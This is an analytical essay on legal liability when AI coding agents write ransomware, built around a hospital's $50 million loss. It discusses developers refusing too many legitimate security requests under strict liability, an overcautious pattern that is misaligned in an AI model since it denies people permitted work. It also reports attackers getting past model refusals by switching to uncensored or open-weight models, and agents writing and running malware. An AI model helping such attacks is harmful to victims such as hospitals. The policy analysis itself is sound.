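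For open-weight models, the useful experiment is to give competent programmers a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro and measure how much they spend to restore the malware-writing ability its developer removed. Removing that ability is hardly a precaution if they can restore it for $500 in an afternoon. But if restoring it takes $5 million and a team of specialists, a developer that skipped the step would have left out a safeguard that stops nearly every ordinary criminal.

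## Can a victim prove which agent wrote the malware?

A developer's safeguards matter in court only if the hospital can show that this developer's model wrote the ransomware. Every civil claim, even under strict liability, requires evidence connecting the loss to a particular defendant. The hospital starts with locked servers and a ransom note, and these rarely show which company's model wrote the code.

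To win against the developer, the hospital has to show which model the attacker used, through which product, and what he told the agent to do. It must also show that the agent made a difference. The product matters because one model can reach users through many products with different safeguards. The instructions matter because a developer looks much more careless if it missed an open request for ransomware than if it was fooled by a disguised one.

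### Traces in the code

The malware itself may contain clues. The security company Arctic Wolf searched malware collections for signs of AI and found 22,331 files between February 2025 and February 2026. Typical signs were tutorial-style comments, numbered task lists and emoji. Some files contained the citation markers that DeepSeek's model inserts when it searches the web. In a sample that analysts checked by hand, more than half the filenames began with "deepseek_".

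A citation marker is fairly good evidence of which model wrote the code, but it doesn't identify the account. Attackers can also delete such traces, or add false ones to implicate another company. Arctic Wolf linked only 1.4 percent of the files, about 310, to known attackers. It warns that AI makes attribution harder, because state hackers and petty criminals who use the same model produce similar code.

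The style of malware often doesn't point to a particular model. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a script that the security company Huntress recovered from a June attack. It was titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED" and had a placeholder server name and far too many colours in its output. An AI probably wrote it, but many models could have produced a script with those features.

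Malware that contacts a model while it runs is easier to trace. About 7 percent of Arctic Wolf's files contained an API key, which a developer can match to an account. Google has seen malware request new code from its Gemini model during an attack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026). A hospital's network records might show the time of such a request. But the key may be stolen, and ordinary ransomware doesn't need to contact the model once the agent has written it.

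### How investigators identified the agent in known cases

The best evidence has come from attackers' mistakes. Check Point's researchers first took VoidLink for the work of a large team and found nothing in the finished program to contradict that. They discovered their error because the coding product, TRAE, had automatically saved the author's instructions in helper files, which the author then left on an open server. Check Point Research said investigators almost never see such material.

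Even those files identified only the product, not the model running inside it. Recreating the code would not identify the model either, because the plans were so detailed that different models would probably have produced similar programs.

Another attacker left a nearly complete record on a server he had broken into, where he ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 sessions from the server, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. The sessions showed which products he used and what instructions he gave, many of them vague. They also contained his name and location because he had asked the same agent to edit his CV, according to BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses many similar logs that Cisco's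 security researchers collected from attackers' machines. A hospital can't search an attacker's machine, so it depends on the police or a security company to find and share such logs.

When nobody recovers the attacker's files, the public usually learns from the model's developer which model the attacker used. Anthropic's reports revealed the 2025 espionage campaign, the thefts from at least 17 organisations and the British ransomware kits. Recovered files mattered more in the cases that became public in 2026, including VoidLink and the attacks on online retailers. These published cases can't show how often victims of AI-written malware learn which model wrote it.

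Developers know much more than they publish. Anthropic wrote a summary of the activity on each of the 832 accounts it banned, but a hospital cannot tell whether any of those accounts belonged to its attacker. In its September report, Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company. A developer that tells a victim about an attack may be giving evidence to a future plaintiff.

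### Getting the developer's logs

The developer of a hosted agent may have recorded every instruction and command, but it may not keep the record for long. OpenAI has normally deleted business customers' records after 30 days, and some customers can arrange for it to keep none. If the agent wrote the ransomware on January 10 and the attacker used it on March 1, a developer with a 30-day limit would have deleted the session on February 9, nearly three weeks before the hospital was attacked.

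A developer may keep conversations longer if its software has flagged them. Anthropic's privacy policy in 2025 allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years. The records most likely to be deleted are therefore those of attackers the developer never noticed.

American courts require a company to preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so the hospital should immediately write to any developer it suspects. In May 2025, a judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. She later ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The preservation order applied to OpenAI, not its users, although Krook cites the case as precedent for making users under investigation keep their chat logs.

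The newspaper already knew which company to sue. In the United States, a hospital that doesn't know which company's agent wrote the malware could sue the unnamed attacker and ask the court for subpoenas to the most likely developers. English courts can order an innocent company that has become mixed up in a wrong to identify the wrongdoer. In either country, a judge would want some reason to think that the company had relevant records, and a request to search every customer's conversations would probably fail.

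### The incentive to keep fewer logs

A developer that deletes its logs quickly faces less risk from a negligence suit. If its software flagged the hospital's attacker nine times, those warnings are the hospital's best evidence that the developer was careless. If the developer had erased them after a week, the hospital might never have learned of them.

Developers can have honest reasons to delete logs, which contain customers' confidential code and would be valuable to thieves. But they can also defend themselves with logs, by showing that the attacker disguised his request or used a competitor's model. Krook would strengthen that motive to keep logs by requiring a developer that blames a jailbreak for the harm to prove who the user was and that the user had bypassed the safeguards.

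A legislature could require developers to keep logs. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems, a category that usually excludes coding agents. A duty limited to flagged accounts would intrude less on privacy. In the earlier monitoring example, the developer would keep records for about 10,100 of its million accounts and could delete the rest on its normal schedule. But it would then lose the records of any criminal its software had missed.

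Courts can also draw conclusions from missing records. Under the US federal rules, a judge may tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. A seven-day deletion policy adopted years before the attack would hardly show that intent.

California's Supreme Court was more favorable to plaintiffs in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and son had drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign, and nobody saw how it happened. Because a lifeguard would have been a witness, the court made the motel prove that the lack of one had not caused the deaths.

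A similar presumption would be appropriate against a developer that broke a legal duty to keep logs, if other evidence already pointed to its model. Without that condition, the hospital could accuse each AI company in turn. The EU's new product liability rules already contain a presumption against companies that withhold evidence. Neither presumption would help if the malware came from an open-weight model, because its developer never had the logs.

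### Whether the attacker needed the agent

Proving that the agent wrote the ransomware doesn't prove that the agent caused the loss. In a negligence case, the usual test is to ask what the attacker would have done if the developer had refused the request or suspended the account.

The hospital's case is easiest if the attacker was a novice. The man in the OALABS case could hardly have broken into 14 companies alone. He typed instructions such as "recon this" and let the agent find weaknesses and write the code to exploit them.

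The developer's best answer would be that a novice can switch models. Biasini describes an attacker who met resistance from one model and moved to an uncensored version, which did the work. But switching was difficult in early 2026, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026). Criminals estimated that training a useful model of their own would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take 3 to 12 months. One seller of attack tools called running models locally "more of a burden than something productive". If the attack happened in that period, the hospital could use this evidence, but it will become less persuasive as open-weight models improve.

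If the attackers were a professional team, the developer can argue that they would have written the ransomware themselves. The hospital would reply that this would have taken them much longer. VoidLink was running after about a week, though its plan had allowed months. If the hospital had been due to replace its vulnerable servers in the meantime, the delay alone would have protected it.

Researchers disagree about how much skill still matters. Anthropic found that AI has removed the advantage state hackers had over lone criminals, according to CyberScoop. Biasini found that skill largely determines what attackers achieve with AI, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that novices struggled to get beyond building their tools. One hacker of novice to intermediate skill used an AI-assisted system to scan 9,180 computers and took passwords and code from 54.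 A court would learn more from the attacker's own AI sessions than from either generalisation, because the sessions show what he understood and where he got stuck.

Experts may find that the agent mostly let a gang attack more often. Suppose a gang could attack 10 hospitals a year alone and 25 with an agent. Fifteen of the 25 attacks, or 60 percent, happened because of the agent, though nobody can say which. If courts accepted that figure as proof, all 25 hospitals could recover in full. If the agent raised the number only from 10 to 15, the share would be 33 percent and none could recover, although five were attacked because of it. Some states let patients recover for a lost chance of survival. The same approach would give each of the 15 hospitals in the second example a third of its loss, but courts have rarely used it outside medicine.

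### When more than one model would have been enough

The usual test of causation fails when either of two causes could have done all the damage alone. In 1920, Minnesota's highest court upheld a verdict against a railway whose fire had merged with another before burning the plaintiff's property. The railway could not escape liability by arguing that the other fire would have done the same damage. Otherwise, two careless parties could each blame the other and the victim would get nothing.

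Criminals have built malware called CLOSEDQUORUM that consults DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action and can continue without one of them, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). No single model is necessary, so under the usual test none of the four developers would have caused the harm. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, describes three people who lean on a parked car and send it over a cliff, and treats all three as causes even though any two would have been enough. A court that followed it could treat all four developers the same way, though the hospital would still have to prove that each was careless.

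The rule doesn't cover a model that the attacker never used. If he could have gone to a competitor but didn't, the court has to decide whether he would have switched. The AI may also have made no difference. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* describes a program that uses a model to rank victims' assets by value, but can switch models if one refuses or skip the step.

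In another version of the problem, the hospital knows that two agents each wrote ransomware for the attacker but not which program he used. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet from one of the guns hit him in the eye. California's Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that the pellet wasn't his. The hospital could use this rule if both developers were careless, but not if one had taken reasonable care, because both hunters had been at fault.

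### Dividing the $50 million

Suppose again that the jury assigns 70 percent of the fault to the user, 20 percent to the developer and 10 percent to the hospital. The user's share is $35 million, but he can pay only $100,000, so someone else must bear the remaining $34.9 million.

Under proportionate liability, the hospital bears the unpaid $34.9 million, while under joint and several liability a defendant that can pay must cover it. Some states compromise by having the court divide the unpaid amount among the remaining parties according to their fault. The developer would then pay two-thirds and the hospital would bear one-third.

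| Rule | Developer pays | User pays | Hospital bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate shares | $10.0 million | $0.1 million | $39.9 million |
| Joint and several liability | $44.9 million | $0.1 million | $5.0 million |
| Unpaid share divided by fault | $33.3 million | $0.1 million | $16.6 million |

California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses, the only kind the hospital has. Texas generally applies it only to a defendant with more than half the fault, so the developer would owe $10 million there. Under a *Restatement* rule, a defendant that carelessly failed to guard against a specific intentional wrong must also cover the wrongdoer's share, which would help the hospital in a state that adopted the rule.

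A defendant that pays more than its share can sue the others for contribution. The developer's claim against the user is worthless, but its claim against the product company may be worth something. Suppose the jury moves 5 of the developer's 20 percentage points to that company, which then owes $2.5 million but has only $2 million. Under joint and several liability, the hospital still gets its $45 million, and the developer can recover at most $2 million. Under proportionate shares, the hospital would get $9.6 million, made up of $7.5 million from the developer, $2 million from the product company and $100,000 from the user.

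### Tracing fault through agents' records

Mukherjee and Chang propose a method called Operational Agency for assigning these percentages. A court would treat the goals the agent was built to pursue as evidence of intent, the risks it could predict as evidence of foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of care. The court would then draw a graph linking the people, companies and agents involved, and mark each link as heavy, moderate or light according to how much it contributed to the harm.

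In the hospital's case, the link from the user would have a heavy weight because he asked for ransomware. The link from the developer would have a heavy weight if its logs had shown the danger and nobody acted, but a light one if the user had defeated good safeguards. Weighting the links this way would help a jury distinguish each party's conduct, especially when one agent has started several others.

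But the method doesn't produce a percentage. One jury might treat a heavy link as 20 percent of the fault and another as 40 percent, the difference between $10 million and $20 million. Mukherjee and Chang also acknowledge that the method doesn't address whether the agent caused the loss, which is often the hospital's hardest problem. And they assume that developers automatically retain the necessary safety logs, which is optimistic because a company may delete its records within weeks.

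Krook is more pessimistic about missing records. In one of his scenarios, nobody can identify the user or find the chat logs, so nobody can tell whether the agent followed instructions or acted on its own. Across five scenarios, he counts 20 possible outcomes under criminal law. Someone is clearly liable in one, nobody is liable in nine, and the other ten depend on facts such as what a person knew. But five of the 20 concern the AI agent itself, which can't be liable under current law, so the count makes the liability gap look larger than it is.

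Krook also discusses giving every agent an identifier tied to a person. He doubts this would deter agents, because a user can start a new one with a new identifier. That objection matters less to a hospital, which only needs the identifier to trace the agent to an account. But the identifier wouldn't help if the attacker had used a stolen account or removed the identifier from an open-weight model.

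## What each rule does to spending on safety

A liability rule can prevent attacks even if few victims ever prove their case, because a developer decides how much to spend on safety before anybody sues. Economists judge a rule mainly by this effect, because compensation only shifts the hospital's $50 million loss to the developer, while a safeguard that stops the ransomware prevents the loss.

### Who can prevent the attack most cheaply

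In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. He thought it could often do so by making the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, meaning the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of precautions, so a judge doesn't have to.

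The user could have prevented the ransomware attack at no cost by not requesting it, but he has only $100,000, so the threat of a $50 million judgment would do little to deter him. That leaves the hospital and the companies behind the agent to prevent such attacks. Suppose offline backups would have cost the hospital $200,000 a year. The attacker could have chosen any of roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States, so protecting them all this way would cost about $1.2 billion a year. A developer can monitor one agent for far less. Hospitals should still have backups, because they also protect against attacks that don't involve an agent, and courts can encourage this by reducing the damages a careless hospital can recover.

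The cheapest avoider may be more than one party. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the principle to the chain of companies behind an AI agent and warns that any party that could have reduced the harm will tend to spend too little on safety if it bears no liability.

In 1986, the law professor Reinier Kraakman considered when the law should penalise a "gatekeeper", someone who can stop another person's misconduct by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant who won't approve false accounts. He thought such liability made sense if ordinary penalties couldn't deter the wrongdoer, and if the gatekeeper could detect misconduct at a reasonable cost but had too little reason of its own to intervene. The wrongdoer must also be unable to find a more willing gatekeeper. The developer of a hosted agent meets most of these conditions when the user is poor or abroad. The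 last one is doubtful, because a criminal who loses an account can download an open-weight model.

### Buying a $1 million safeguard

The developer could buy a cheaper monitoring system than the one in the earlier negligence example. Without it, there is a 4 percent chance each year that one of the developer's users will do $50 million of damage to a hospital. The system costs $1 million a year and cuts the chance to 1 percent, which reduces expected harm from $2 million to $500,000 a year. A sensible rule would lead the developer to buy it, because it prevents $1.5 million of expected harm a year for $1 million.

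The table gives the developer's expected yearly cost, which is the price of the monitoring system (if the developer buys it) plus the damages it expects to pay.

| Rule | With monitoring | Without monitoring | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user is liable | $1.0 million | $0 | No |
| Negligence | $1.0 million | $2.0 million | Yes |
| Strict liability | $1.5 million | $2.0 million | Yes |
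| Strict liability, developer pays a 30% share | $1.15 million | $0.6 million | No |
| Negligence, developer has $30 million in assets | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, developer has $30 million in assets | $1.3 million | $1.2 million | No |

If only the user is liable, spending $1 million on monitoring wouldn't reduce the developer's own liability, because the losses fall on other people. The same is true under the intent rule, because failing to monitor users doesn't amount to encouraging them. Under negligence, a developer that monitors owes nothing for the attacks that get through. Under strict liability, it still owes an average of $500,000 a year for those attacks, but this is much less than it would owe without monitoring.

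The example assumes that the developer cares only about its average costs, not about risk or its reputation. It assumes that every victim sues the right company and recovers its full loss, without legal fees. It also assumes that monitoring doesn't inconvenience honest users, and that the attackers it stops don't go elsewhere. Finally, it assumes that the court knows all these figures and sets the standard of care correctly, so the court finds the developer careless only if the developer doesn't monitor.

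A court could easily set the standard of care too low or too high. If judges decided that a careful developer needn't monitor its users, a developer under a negligence rule would owe nothing whether or not it bought the monitoring system, so it wouldn't buy it. Suppose instead that judges required a second review that costs $400,000 a year and cuts the chance of an attack only from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, which saves $50,000 on average. Under negligence, a developer with both reviews would spend $1.4 million and owe nothing, while one that skipped the second would spend $1 million and owe an average of $500,000. The developer would therefore buy the second review, even though it costs $350,000 more than it saves. Under strict liability it would skip the second review, since its total cost would be $1.85 million with it and $1.5 million without.

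### When the developer pays for only part of the harm

A developer with a 30 percent share doesn't buy the system because it pays the whole cost of monitoring and gets less than a third of the benefit. Negligence doesn't solve this problem, because a careless developer with the same share would still owe only $600,000 a year on average, less than the $1 million that monitoring costs. With these figures, monitoring saves the developer money only if its share exceeds 50 percent under negligence, or two-thirds under strict liability. Joint and several liability removes most of the problem, because the hospital can collect the user's share from the developer.

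The developer's incentive to spend on safety falls in the same way when victims can't trace the malware to the agent that wrote it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call this the "disappearing defendant" problem in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. If hospitals could prove which agent wrote the ransomware in only three out of ten attacks, the developer would expect to pay for 30 percent of the harm, even under joint and several liability.

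Jurors usually decide how to divide fault, and they may assign too little to the company when an AI is involved. For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm from generative AI, such as a system that deleted a business's files. About 36 percent assigned some fault to the AI itself in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

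Participants had blamed the AI in 97 of the cases they judged. In 71 of these, at least part of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim rather than to the company that had deployed the system. Many participants scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, but in 26 cases the company ended up with clearly less than that would have given it. One participant had assigned 40 percent of the fault to the company and 15 percent to the AI, but gave the company only 30 percent after the AI's share was reassigned. If the company had taken over the AI's share, it would have had 55 percent, enough to make the monitoring system worth buying under negligence.

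These results may not apply directly to malware. The participants worked alone, whereas real jurors discuss a case before deciding. The cases were also all accidents, and jurors would probably blame a deliberate criminal much more. But that would make the developer's share even smaller, so proportionate liability looks like a poor way to encourage monitoring. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. They found that participants who learned about a rule like this rarely adjusted the shares to avoid it.

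### Developers that can't pay

The last two rows of the table illustrate a result from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company with $30 million treats a $50 million judgment like a $30 million one. Under strict liability, monitoring cuts the chance of losing the $30 million from 4 percent to 1 percent. That saves the company $900,000 a year, less than the system costs. Under negligence, monitoring removes the risk of liability and saves $1.2 million.

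The monitoring system is therefore worth buying for a developer with more than $25 million in assets under negligence, compared with about $33.3 million under strict liability. The small product company with $2 million would not buy it under either rule, because its expected loss without monitoring is only $80,000 a year. Like Shavell's model, the example leaves out the effect of the monitoring bill on the company's assets.

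The advantage of negligence depends on how courts handle causation. One in four of the attacks on an unmonitored service would have succeeded even with monitoring. If courts could identify those attacks and excuse the developer for them, the $30 million company would owe $900,000 a year without monitoring, and it would no longer buy the system. The legal scholar Marcel Kahan made this general point in 1989. In practice, a court often couldn't tell which attacks monitoring would have stopped. It would find that monitoring would probably have stopped each one, so the developer would pay for every attack and still have a reason to buy the system.

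Insurance could give poorer companies better incentives, but they have little reason to buy it. If the $30 million company insured itself for the full $50 million, two-fifths of its premium would cover damages it could not have paid on its own. Shavell shows that even a risk-averse company will go without insurance if its assets are low enough. If the law makes it buy insurance and the insurer can't check whether it monitors its users, the company will have less reason to be careful.

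In Shavell's model, nobody buys liability insurance under negligence, because taking care is cheaper than being liable and leaves nothing to insure. In practice, companies do buy it because courts make mistakes. The model still helps explain why *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that liability without fault generally complements insurers' oversight of AI developers.

A legislature could instead bar companies with too few assets from offering agents. Shavell (2005) finds that a minimum asset requirement reduces the number of people who take risks they can't pay for, but also excludes some whose activity would benefit society. A $50 million minimum would keep out both the careless product company and a careful start-up whose agent only repairs old software.

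### How widely to offer the agent

The example so far treats the number of users as fixed. In a 1980 article, Shavell pointed out that harm also depends on how much of an activity people do, and that negligence does little to limit that amount. A careful driver who takes twice as many trips will cause more accidents, but owes nothing for them under negligence. Under strict liability, the driver would have to consider whether each trip was worth the risk.

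A developer makes the same kind of decision when it chooses its customers. Suppose it already monitors its users, and selling the agent to anonymous customers would add $400,000 a year to its profits. The sales would also raise the annual chance of an attack from 1 percent to 2 percent, adding $500,000 a year to expected harm. Under negligence, the developer would make these sales if courts regarded its monitoring as sufficient. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $100,000 a year on them, so it wouldn't make them.

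Strict liability gives the better result here only if the developer's profit is the whole benefit of the sale. Suppose the new customers include volunteers who maintain free software, and the agent is worth $300,000 more to them and the public than they pay for it. The total benefit would then be $700,000, more than the expected harm, but a strictly liable developer would still refuse to sell. This is Ramakrishnan's objection about benefits that developers can't charge for. The choice between the two rules therefore depends partly on whether developers currently sell to too many people or too few.

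### Bargaining between the developer and product companies

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies its model to several competing companies. Each company can pay for its own safety training, but only the developer's work makes the model safer for all of them. The developer may spend too little because it has to bargain over its fees and captures only part of the benefit. For example, a $1 million improvement might save each of ten companies $150,000, or $1.5 million in all. If the developer could recover only half of that, $750,000, through higher fees, it wouldn't make the improvement.

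In Tsoy's model, new liability gives the developer more reason to invest in safety, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which reduces what the companies produce and what they gain from investing. The first effect is larger if safety work can remove most of the new liability. If much of the harm is unavoidable, liability may reduce investment.

Tsoy also finds that moving some liability from the product companies to the developer would change only the fees, because the developer would raise its prices to cover the liability. This assumes that product companies can pay for the harm they cause. The company in the hospital's case can pay only $2 million, so moving the liability would make the developer responsible for most of the remaining $48 million, which neither company would otherwise pay. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks and focuses on smaller errors that more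 training data can reduce, so it applies better to a chatbot that gives bad advice than to ransomware.

### What deters attackers

Research on AI developers' incentives is still mostly models and experiments, so evidence of how people respond to enforcement has to come from other fields. Denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or connection with traffic until it stops working, are useful to study because researchers can count them. *Cybercrime deterrence and international legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) used attacks recorded in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008, and estimated that enforcing the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime reduced attacks by at least 11.8 percent. Countries that enforced it but opted out of parts of its international cooperation saw no such reduction.

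HKUST Business School (2017), summarising the same study, reports that attacks fell by up to 68.7 percent in countries that enforced the whole treaty. Only 23 of the 106 countries had signed, 12 of them with reservations, so this larger figure comes from very few countries. Those countries may also have been improving their policing in other ways. Attacks increased in countries that didn't enforce the treaty, which suggests that some attackers switched to victims there.

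The study supports holding users liable where police forces cooperate. Attackers seemed especially concerned about whether countries would preserve stored computer data for one another, which would include the logs of a hosted agent. But the study measured the effect of threatening attackers, so it can't show how a company would react to being liable for what its customers do.

Booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, are closer to a hosted agent because a customer with no technical skill can pay $10 to $20 a month and have the service carry out the attacks. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues fitted a statistical trend to weekly attack numbers from June 2016 to April 2019 and examined the periods when attacks fell well below it.

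The largest police operation came in December 2018, when the FBI seized 15 web addresses and announced the arrest of three operators. Attacks fell by about 32 percent for ten weeks. Closing the section of Hack Forums where booters advertised cut attacks by 30 percent for 13 weeks. Takedowns of single sites had shorter effects, and well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. After one takedown led by Dutch police, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge.

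The researchers had no control group, and they looked for falls in the data before matching events to them, so they could have mistaken a coincidence for an effect. Their evidence on warnings is more convincing because it includes a comparison. For six months, British police bought search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on Britain stopped growing, while attacks on the United States kept rising.

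A much larger operation began in December 2022, when police seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 of the largest booters. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that over half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day, but with 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors. Worldwide attacks fell by 20 to 40 percent, for six weeks at most. A second round of seizures in May 2023 made little difference. The finding that the market soon recovered is more credible because some of the researchers had helped with the operation and had reason to hope it would work.

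These results suggest that a developer will achieve little by banning criminals once a year. A hosted service can ban them every day, which police can't do to booters, but it should expect them to return under other names. The closure on Hack Forums also supports Kraakman's case for gatekeepers. The forum's owner acted after a phone call from an FBI agent, and attacks fell by about as much as they did after the FBI's seizures and arrests two years later. However, everyone involved knew what booters sold, whereas a developer has to find the criminals among many honest programmers.

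### Whether liability stops useful products

The strongest evidence that liability can stop useful products comes from medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants. Material suppliers then began to abandon the whole implant market. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out the jaw and breast implants at the centre of the lawsuits. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36 percent relative to other devices.

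Galasso and Luo also compared American companies with foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere, because patenting might have fallen if patients had lost confidence in implants. The American companies' patenting fell more. DuPont's own innovation didn't suffer, since implants were a small part of its business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. They estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from avoiding unsafe ones.

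A developer of a general-purpose model is in a position similar to DuPont's if security work brings in 1 percent of its revenue and most of its legal risk. It could stop serving security companies without losing much money, but this would hurt the companies that build defensive tools on its model. DuPont could do little to make a jaw implant safer except stop selling the polymer, whereas a developer can stay in the market and monitor security companies or check their identities.

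Lawsuits against medical-device makers have had milder effects than the suits against DuPont. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) covers 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020. During major litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, a sued company became about 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of a new product in the same category. The decline didn't spread to other categories and ended soon after the litigation did. The companies kept patenting at the same rate, and the devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than their earlier ones.

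Other research has found that liability encourages innovation. Viscusi and Moore reported in 1993 that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, though this is only a correlation. Galasso and Luo found in an earlier study that medical-device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors there had less reason to demand safer equipment.

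Patients and doctors want safe medical devices, so the maker of a safer one may sell more. But the hospital in the ransomware case isn't the AI developer's customer, and criminals prefer an agent with weak safeguards, so liability would have to provide more of the developer's incentive to spend on safety. Seven years is also a very long delay for companies that replace their models every few months.

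### Whether developers would refuse too much

A rule that punishes only one kind of mistake can encourage the other, as in American copyright law. An online service can avoid damages for its users' infringement if, among other things, it promptly removes material after a valid complaint. It risks a lawsuit if it ignores a valid complaint but usually loses little by obeying an invalid one. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2017) found in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* that surprisingly many complaints were of doubtful validity, and that both software and people made mistakes.

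Copyright Evidence's research catalogue entry *Karaganis and Urban (2015)* describes a sample of 1,800 of the 108 million takedown requests that Google Search received in six months of 2013. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* reports that 28 percent of the sample had some problem and that Google was acting on 97.5 percent of all requests. Google therefore probably removed a lot of lawful material, though a flawed complaint can still identify a genuine infringement.

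Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects to the study's funding and to its sample, which consisted mostly of complaints to one company. A survey by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) says that many studies of excessive removal come from people with a particular interest in free expression, and that more data from the other side would be welcome, including on services that fail to remove material when the law requires it.

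Developers would face a similar imbalance under strict liability. A developer could lose $50 million for helping a disguised criminal, while a security tester it refuses has little to sue over. But a developer that turns away a bank's security team may lose a valuable contract, whereas Google loses almost nothing when it removes one search result. Excessive refusals would probably fall hardest on customers who pay little, such as students and volunteers. A negligence rule should cause fewer excessive refusals, since a developer that meets a clear standard gains nothing by refusing more. If the standard is unclear, the developer may refuse extra requests to be safe.

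### Moves to other models

The monitoring example assumed that attackers give up when the developer stops them. If half of them instead succeed with an open-weight or foreign model, the yearly chance of an attack falls only from 4 percent to 2.5 percent. This saves $750,000 in expected harm, less than the system costs. A strictly liable developer would still buy the system, because it isn't liable for attacks that use someone else's model. With these figures, monitoring benefits society only if fewer than a third of the attackers it stops succeed elsewhere.

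That share is probably lower for novices than for skilled criminals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that people need expertise to run and adapt the largest open-weight models, so well-resourced attackers pose most of the risk from those models. This is less reassuring for ransomware, because a smaller model may be good enough.

Liability can also push developers towards open releases. If courts hold a company responsible for a hosted agent because it could have monitored the users, publishing the weights may look legally safer than hosting them. Legislators could prevent this by making an open-weight developer's protection from liability depend on how dangerous its model is. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a similar proposal from the R Street Institute, a think tank, to give broad protection to developers of lower-risk models.

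| Rule | Who spends | On what | Main distortion | Moves to open-weight or foreign models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user is liable | Potential victims | Backups, security staff, insurance | Developers ignore cheap safeguards | Few, since hosted agents remain easy to misuse |
| Developer liable for intended misuse | Developers, but little | Checks on marketing and sales | Developers have little reason to monitor | Few |
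| Negligence | Developers | Safeguards that courts expect | Courts may expect too much or too little, and developers may sell too widely | Criminals, and some testers whose requests developers refuse |
| Strict liability | Developers that can pay | Any safeguard that prevents claims, and limits on access | Developers hold back useful releases, and poorer ones underspend | Criminals and honest users, as access shrinks and prices rise |
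| Operator liability | Businesses that run agents | Permissions, supervision, human approval | Developers have less reason to train safer models | Few, since the operator is liable whichever model it runs |
| Safety rules | Developers the rules cover | Tests, reports and audits | Companies neglect risks that the rules leave out | Customers may prefer cheaper models outside the rules |
| Compulsory insurance | Insured companies | Safeguards that insurers can check | Careful companies pay too much if premiums are flat | Models outside the scheme become cheaper |

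Operator liability is the hardest of these rules to avoid by switching models. A bank that moves its software maintenance from a hosted agent to a foreign open-weight one would still be liable if the agent broke into a hospital, and it would no longer have a developer monitoring the service. That gives the bank a reason to choose the safer model even if the law can't reach the developer. The rule doesn't give the man with $100,000 the same reason, because he will choose whichever model writes the ransomware.
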